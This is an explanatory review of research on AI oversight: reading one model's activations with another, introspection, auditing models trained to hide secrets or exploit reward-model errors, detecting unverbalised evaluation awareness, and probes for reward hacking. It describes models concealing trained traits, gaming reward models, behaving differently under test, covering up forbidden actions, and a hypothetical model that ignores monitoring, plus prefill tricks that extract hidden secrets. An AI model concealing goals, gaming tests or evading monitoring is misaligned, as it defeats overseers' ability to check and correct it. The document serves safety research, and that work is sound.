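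Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B use activations of a different length from those of Llama-3.1-8B, so each needed a linear projection to convert the Llama-3.1-8B activations to its own length. For Qwen, the projection started from random values and was trained along with the rest of the reader. For the 70B model, the researchers also tried training the projection beforehand to turn the 8B model's activation on a text into one close to the 70B model's activation on the same text.

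The first score in the table is a judge model's rating of how well the description matched the published label. The other two use the simulator score, which is the correlation between real activations and those predicted from a description. All three scores are out of 100.

| Reader | New features, match with label | New features, simulator score | Complete activations, simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
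| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training as a reader | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The differences were modest on features but large on complete activations, where an untrained copy of the subject scored about twice as high as the trained Qwen reader, though the copy was given its best result from five attempts. Even copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 38.9, better than Qwen or either version of the 70B reader. So a reader from another family can seem competent on the kind of input it trained on and still do badly on the activations a checker most wants to read.

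The 70B reader's size didn't make up for the difference in coordinates between the two spaces. Aligning the spaces beforehand raised its score on complete activations by a factor of 2.7 and also improved its results on features, but it still scored below the subject itself on complete activations.

Copies of the subject also learned from less data. With 1,024 training features per layer, under 1% of the total, the Llama reader reached 89% of its final score on complete activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was much lower than Llama's.

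Millicent Li and colleagues, whose tests on invented people appear in the previous section, also tested whether a model can read the activations of a model from another family. They trained Ministral on Llama 3.1's activations and asked it everyday questions about the passages Llama processed. On countries' currencies, accuracy was 0.79 when Llama read its own activations and 0.00 when Ministral read them. On athletes' sports, it fell from 0.84 to 0.20. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama's figures are averages over 15 layers and Ministral's come from one layer. But at that layer alone, Llama still scored 0.78 on currencies.

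Ministral answered 85% of the currency questions correctly when it could read the text, so the problem was getting the information out of Llama's activations rather than a lack of knowledge.

More extensive training can largely solve this problem. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) puts an adapter between the subject and the reader. The adapter converts an activation into artificial tokens that the reader can process like words. It first learns to help the reader reconstruct the subject's input, using about 469,000 examples. Then the adapter and part of the reader learn to answer questions, using about 950,000 examples.

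With this training, Qwen3-4B read Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as Llama did. On a measure of word overlap with the right answers, Qwen scored 0.274 overall and Llama 0.286. The gap was wider on precise facts (0.265 against 0.295), while Qwen was slightly ahead on summaries (0.270 against 0.264). Researchers could also move a reader trained on one model to another by training only a new adapter.

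So the fall to 0.00 doesn't rule out models from different families reading each other. But the adapter's training and tests mainly concern what the input text contained, so they don't show whether such a reader would report B's idea of safety or its own.

### Is the advantage introspection?

A model's advantage in reading itself might come from introspection, an ability to examine its own internal states. A simpler possible explanation is that a copy of the subject already uses the same coordinates, so its layers can process the subject's activations without learning a translation.

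Belinda Li and colleagues' results give some support to the simpler explanation, that performance depends on how similar the models' activations are. Llama-3-8B, a different but closely related model, did as well as the subject itself on features and nearly as well on complete activations. Training the projection first also removed part of the 70B model's disadvantage.

Shared coordinates can't explain all of their findings. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint. A reader saw the question as text, without any activations, and predicted whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and what the answer would be. A copy of Qwen trained for this task got the complete prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama reader and 8.9% for Qwen without training. The trained copy may have worked out how it would answer the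 question itself, which would usually match the subject's answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. The model must also have what they call a second-order representation, a state that represents something about another of its states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing the activation as one of its own states.

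They review several experiments that seem to support introspection. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models with the same information. The models might have done this by running through the task internally, as the copy of Qwen may have done. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using random weights for different factors, and the models could then report those weights accurately. But the models could have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring each choice as they made it.

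Singh and colleagues reran a third experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues had labelled sentences according to a model's activations. Given labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it had access to its internal states. However, many of the labels reflected the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

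They found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a model received false evidence against a fact it had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict how strongly its own layers favoured each answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted the right one of three levels for the learned answer 48% of the time. A simple probe given only the initial embeddings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57%. Predicting the level as well as the model did therefore didn't require access to its later activations.

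In the best-known experiment on the other side, Lindsey (2025) added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models, and the models could sometimes detect the change. The input contained no sign of the change, so the test does require privileged access. But a model could pass by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting that someone had altered its activations.

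To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept without anyone changing its activations. Four open models often reported tampering here too, even when instructed to distinguish these cases from actual tampering. Lindsey's Claude models weren't available to outside researchers, so this experiment doesn't establish how those models would have responded. Lederman and Mahowald separately object that models can detect a change without being able to identify the concept.

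In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found a set of internal representations that models can report, control and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Their claim is about what these representations do, not whether models have subjective experience. If B's rule about monitoring is part of that automatic processing, B might apply the rule without being able to report it.

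A checker can benefit from a copy's advantage without settling whether that advantage is introspection. But a reader made from B also starts with B's concept of safety. When it reports that B requires only passing tests for safety, it may be reading B's activations or reporting its own rule, and both would normally give the same answer. The answers would differ if a long conversation changed what B meant by safety, because a reader relying on its own rule would still report the old definition.

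### Can a weaker model read a stronger one?

A checker will sometimes be weaker than the system it checks, particularly when that system is new. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), tsogt argued that the Platonic representation hypothesis is right and that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The essay starts with a party game in which players describe a secret word using only 33 permitted words. This is often easy for simple concepts such as chocolate.

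*Plato's Key* offers some support. The table shows success rates when a donor's activation replaced the recipient's, with the rate for the recipient's own activation in brackets.

| Pair of models | Larger donor, smaller recipient | Smaller donor, larger recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 1.5B | 39% (63%) | 43% (65%) |
| Llama, 3.1-8B and 3.2-3B | 43% (46%) | 45% (53%) |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 9B | 39% (53%) | 45% (51%) |

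The smaller models could use the larger models' activations, though slightly less well than the larger models could use theirs. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also used a 4-billion-weight reader on a 12-billion-weight subject. Compared with having the subject read itself, this cut the computing time of each training stage by more than half and increased prediction error only slightly.

Neither result tests whether a weak model can read a concept that only a strong model has, which is the case that would worry a checker most. Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could recall, so the weak model never had to interpret anything that only the strong one had learned. If a strong model sorts releases by a property that the weak reader has no concept of, a close match on countries and capitals won't supply one. The reader may be able to describe the property as a combination of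 simpler ideas, as a player of the party game would, but it might also pick the nearest familiar idea and output "safe".

Older evidence also suggests that larger subject models are harder to describe. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that in OpenAI's 2023 work on labelling neurons, scores rose slowly as the labelling model grew but fell sharply as the subject model grew. Those labelling models worked only from marked text, so a newer reader that takes in activations directly might do better.

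Developers could test a weak reader by giving a strong model a concept that the reader lacks. For example, A's developers could check that the reader doesn't understand a combination of two technical conditions, then train a larger model to call a release safe only if both are met. They would fit the translation on other concepts and ask the reader to describe the new one. If the description let another model predict the larger model's verdicts on new releases, including those that meet only one condition, the reader would have conveyed a concept it didn't already have.

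## Does access to internals beat asking questions?

Reading B's activations takes A far more effort than questioning B. A needs B's weights, or a provider that will share activations, and usually a reader trained for B. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the activations reveal things that B's answers don't. To find out how often they do, researchers have to try both kinds of access on the same subject and know the right answer beforehand.

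### Planting something to find

Researchers can't check findings about an ordinary model against a known answer, so they use model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden trait. A copy of B trained to secretly require a blue seal would be one example. In an auditing game, an auditor (a person or an AI agent) tries to identify the trait with a given set of tools, and the researchers compare how often auditors succeed with each set.

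Results on such models may not carry over to ordinary ones. For an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained some models on little besides the models' secrets. The secret then affected the activations so strongly that, for one kind of secret, methods that read internals looked unrealistically good. Cywiński and colleagues trained the models again with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret material, but each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning. They suspect that a trait acquired over long and varied training would be more spread out and harder to find.

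But the comparison is also biased against questioning, because researchers usually train a model organism to deny its trait. Questioning would look better on a model with nothing to hide. B has no reason to conceal that it ignores monitoring, so if A asks whether an unmonitored release is safe to deploy, B will say yes.

### Three secrets

Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of secret-keeping model:

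- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- The gender model answers questions on health or lifestyle as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), and denies knowing the user's gender.
- The hidden-constraint model receives an extra instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.

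In the main comparison, the prompts were direct demands for the secret, and the models often refused. A smaller model, told what kind of secret to look for, acted as the auditor. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

The most effective methods needed access only to the model's outputs. They made the model complete a sentence that was already started. In one version, the model's answer began with "My secret is:". In the other, the model had to complete the user's message at a point where the user was about to guess the secret correctly. The models had learned to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but that training may not have covered writing as the user. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the hidden constraint. Nearly every method failed on the secret word because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English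 word, though prompting the model to give the word in another language helped.

The internal methods included sparse autoencoder features and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network directly into scores for possible next words. They improved the auditor's guesses on gender and on the constraint, but less than sentence completion did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without recalling its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret then. The internal methods significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings when the prompts were ordinary requests that made the models use what they knew. Similarly, A is more likely to find B's rule in activations recorded while B is judging a release than in those recorded while B is declining to discuss its rules.

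*Activation Oracles* tested its question-answering readers, called oracles, on the same three kinds of model, with 20 secret words. An oracle received the activations from a whole prompt and one direct question. For each kind of secret, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on separate prompts. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59% against 52% on the hidden constraint. They also did better than earlier internal methods on gender.

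The oracles did at least as well as the best output-only methods on the secret word and on gender. They did clearly worse on the hidden constraint, where sentence completion had scored above 90%.

Despite their success on the secret word, the oracles still got it wrong about four times in five. On gender, a good result could depend on the learning rate used in training. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

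The strongest output-only method needs an interface that lets the checker write part of the user's message and have the model finish it, which standard access doesn't normally include. An agent that can only send B messages would have to rely on conversation. That might be enough, since Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model could probably uncover these secrets by talking to the subject for longer. On the more everyday task of identifying hallucinations, *Activation Oracles* reports that an oracle could succeed from a single activation, but that simple prompts also did well in an informal test.

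### Models trained on bad advice

The same paper tested models whose hidden trait was a bad habit. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to give risky financial advice, encourage danger in extreme sports or give bad medical advice, with one habit per copy and six subjects in total. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, so most of the subjects behaved normally on other topics.

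Here the researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the oracle the difference with the question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent then used the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had done. An earlier method also starts from this difference, but uses it to steer the model and has an untrained reader describe the difference. That method needed about 100 trial runs per task to find the right steering strength.

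Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, slightly better than auditors that only questioned the models. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject matter, such as risky finance. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model more generally, which may have been impossible because only one of the six models showed any broader misbehaviour.

If B is a fine-tuned version of a public model, A could subtract activations in the same way. With a result as good as these, A would learn that the fine-tuning concerned software releases. A would still have to discover that B ignores monitoring, and could probably do that faster by asking a few well-chosen questions.

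### Finding one cause behind many habits

Questions are less useful when the checker can see odd behaviour but not the reason for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the errors of reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, in place of a person.

The subject was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the subject to act on 47 of them and to hide why. To win, an auditor had to establish that the subject knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, rather than just list its habits.

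The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original experiment. It could always talk to the subject. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, search the training data or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method that checks descriptions of activations by rebuilding the activations from them.

Agents that had an NLA but no access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without an NLA succeeded in fewer than 3%, even when they had other tools for reading internals. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found that descriptions of the subject's activations referred to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

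Access to internals clearly beat questioning here, although the NLA still failed in at least 85% of runs. Its success also depended on prior knowledge about which layer to use. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network produced text about particular habits but never about reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model would not have earlier findings to help choose the layer.

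The model that writes the descriptions also started as a copy of the subject, so its weights contained the invented study. Some mentions of the study may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was describing. That hardly matters for finding out what the subject knows, but it weakens the evidence that the knowledge was active when the subject wrote the recipe.

Searching the training data worked better when the agent had only the first part of it, which contained the synthetic documents. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The NLA added nothing here and was sometimes a distraction. When the agent had all the data, it seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and mainly searched those. The NLA raised its success rate in this case. NLAs never significantly increased the number of habits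 that agents found, since ordinary conversation could already bring those habits out.

### Does Claude suspect a test?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. If B recognises that A's questions are a test, it may apply a stricter standard of safety than it does in real use. Developers usually look for signs of this in what a model writes, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

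Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with the measure described earlier, which counts a response as aware if the NLA's description of any of 50 random tokens mentions a test. Nobody knows what Claude believed, so they varied the circumstances in three ways and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

The first change was to compare tests with real use. Descriptions showed awareness of being tested in 16% of responses to a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but under 1% on conversations from claude.ai. Two of 50 internal coding sessions were flagged, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as a rough level of background noise and found more than 5% awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in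 writing.

The second change was to steer Claude towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations tried, including two on which Claude never mentioned being tested. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the activation passed to the NLA contained the steering vector, so the descriptions may have reflected that vector rather than anything Claude believed.

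The third change made the test prompts more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Claude's own words revealed more than the descriptions did on one evaluation, the blackmail test described earlier, which was also the only one where Claude mentioned being tested in more than 5% of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. A figure of 20% does not mean that Claude thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

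Some of the descriptions that counted as aware named a benchmark or said that a task matched a benchmark's format. Recognising a programming benchmark's format is not quite the same as believing that one's answers are being graded. A checker would have to test separately whether Claude would behave differently.

The study compared the descriptions with what Claude volunteered, not with what it would have said if asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) which suggest that asking would have revealed a good deal. When AISI asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who only read transcripts would have concluded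 that the newer model was less aware of being tested. The question may have prompted some of the extra recognition, so the 45.5% doesn't measure how often Opus 4.6 had suspected a test while it was working.

### Testing the detectors against a known signal

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, provides what the Claude study lacked, a label to check the detectors against. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol, which then served as the label for each response. The detectors contained no information about this label because the researchers had built them all from the original model.

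The symbol's frequency did depend on cues about evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of responses. This rose to 94% when the system prompt said the model was being evaluated, and fell to zero when the prompt said it was not.

The researchers tested ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens and a set of activation oracles, all of which read activations from before the symbol appeared. The Jacobian Lens resembles the logit lens but accounts for the average effect of the remaining layers. The table shows how often the best version of each method would rank a response with the symbol above one without it, where guessing would score 50%.

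| Method | Real user chats | BBH reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens | 82% | 78% | 66% | 52% | 72% |
| Linear probe | 79% | 85% | 51% | 53% | 66% |
| Activation oracle | 56% | 72% | 70% | 52% | 63% |

No method worked on all four sets of prompts, and none did clearly better than chance on Triggers. The BBH scores are hard to interpret, because the first word of a prompt alone predicted the symbol with 97% accuracy on the same scale. The researchers also chose the best version of each method after seeing the scores, which inflates the scores of all three.

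The label is also imperfect. Even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, the symbol was missing from 29% of responses on EvalAwareBench and 38% on the real chats, so a detector that correctly found awareness in those responses would have been scored as wrong. The symbol was common on exam-style questions, where the original model often remarked that it was looking at a test question. It was rare on safety tests, where the original model more often suspected that somebody was testing its intentions. Safety researchers worry most about that suspicion, but the organism is a better test of whether detectors pick up awareness of exam-like formats.

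The paper did not test NLAs, so it doesn't contradict the results on Claude. But it shows that a measure can look reasonable on average and still be unreliable for a particular response. A would need a measure that is reliable for individual responses to know whether B had treated one set of questions as a test.

### Training a model to report on itself

Follow-up questions are a poor test of what a model can report, because developers seldom train models to describe themselves accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) added that training. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, alongside the usual user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and can use everything the assistant computed during the conversation, but the observer's answers are not added to the assistant's input.

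In half of its first training questions, the observer saw a user's message and predicted something about the assistant's reply. The researchers checked the prediction against five sampled replies. In the other half, an instruction hidden from the observer had given the assistant a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation. Extra training kept the assistant's behaviour close to what it had been.

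The researchers then compared ways of detecting bad behaviour on five tests, which covered sycophancy, lies about science questions with a dangerous context, cheating on coding tasks, false claims such as having run code, and estimates skewed by the model's values. The scores mean the same as in the previous table.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 90.7% |
| Same training, but the assistant answers for itself | 87.7% |
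| General honesty training, then a follow-up question | 86.4% |
| Another model reading the transcript | 82.8% |
| Activation oracle | 79.6% |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 77.6% |

This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of access on one ordinary model. Reading activations scored only two points higher than asking the model, and an outside model given only the transcript scored higher than both. Training the subject model to answer made a much bigger difference than either kind of access.

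The observer's advantage seems to come partly from sharing the assistant's weights. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 68.4% and 64.7%. But the outside model that read transcripts without any of this training scored 82.8%, so the two trained outsiders must have had some other weakness too. The gap of about eight points between that score and the observer's 90.7% is probably a fairer measure of what the observer gained.

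These scores come from the probabilities each method assigned to the possible answers. When the methods had to reason in text and write down a probability, the observer scored 82.3% and an outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 82.2%. A checker that sees only text might therefore gain little from the observer. The coding test had only 40 cases, and the researchers didn't test the observer on models with hidden objectives or grade its open-ended answers.

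Training the observer also changed the assistant. On new responses from the retrained assistant, asking an ordinary follow-up question scored 89.2%, close to the observer's 89.9%. Every other method also improved on average. The researchers don't know why, but having an outside model read the transcripts improved least, which suggests that the assistant's misbehaviour hadn't simply become more obvious.

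B's developer could train such an observer and let A question it. A could ask whether B would still call a release safe with monitoring off, but A can learn that by giving B that case. An observer would be more useful for questions that rerunning B can't settle, such as whether the passing tests or the team lead's note decided a verdict when either would have been enough. Its training doesn't guarantee accurate answers to such questions, because the researchers could reward only answers they could check against behaviour. They also advise against using an observer's reports to train the model it observes, since that model can learn to become harder to read.

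### What developers do now

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons is that transcripts may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring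 that inspects activations directly.

Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, but if they question it afterwards, they may get only a plausible story. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has recently put significant effort into such investigations.

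In investigations, developers use descriptions of activations mostly to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case where Claude had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and had relied on that result. The researchers then traced which features influenced the answer, and found that Claude's earlier result had more influence than the tool's.

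When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the descriptions led the team to a fault in the training data. Some prompts had been translated into English, but their responses had been left in the original language. The team could confirm this by looking at the data, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

Descriptions take so much compute that developers can use them only on selected passages once a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. For continuous monitoring, they need a method that takes less compute, such as a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, and that probes can detect it in real time. Such a probe suits a developer who already knows what to look for. If A's developer knew that B ignored monitoring,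 a probe on B's activations could flag every unmonitored release, but a line of code that read the monitoring setting could do the same.
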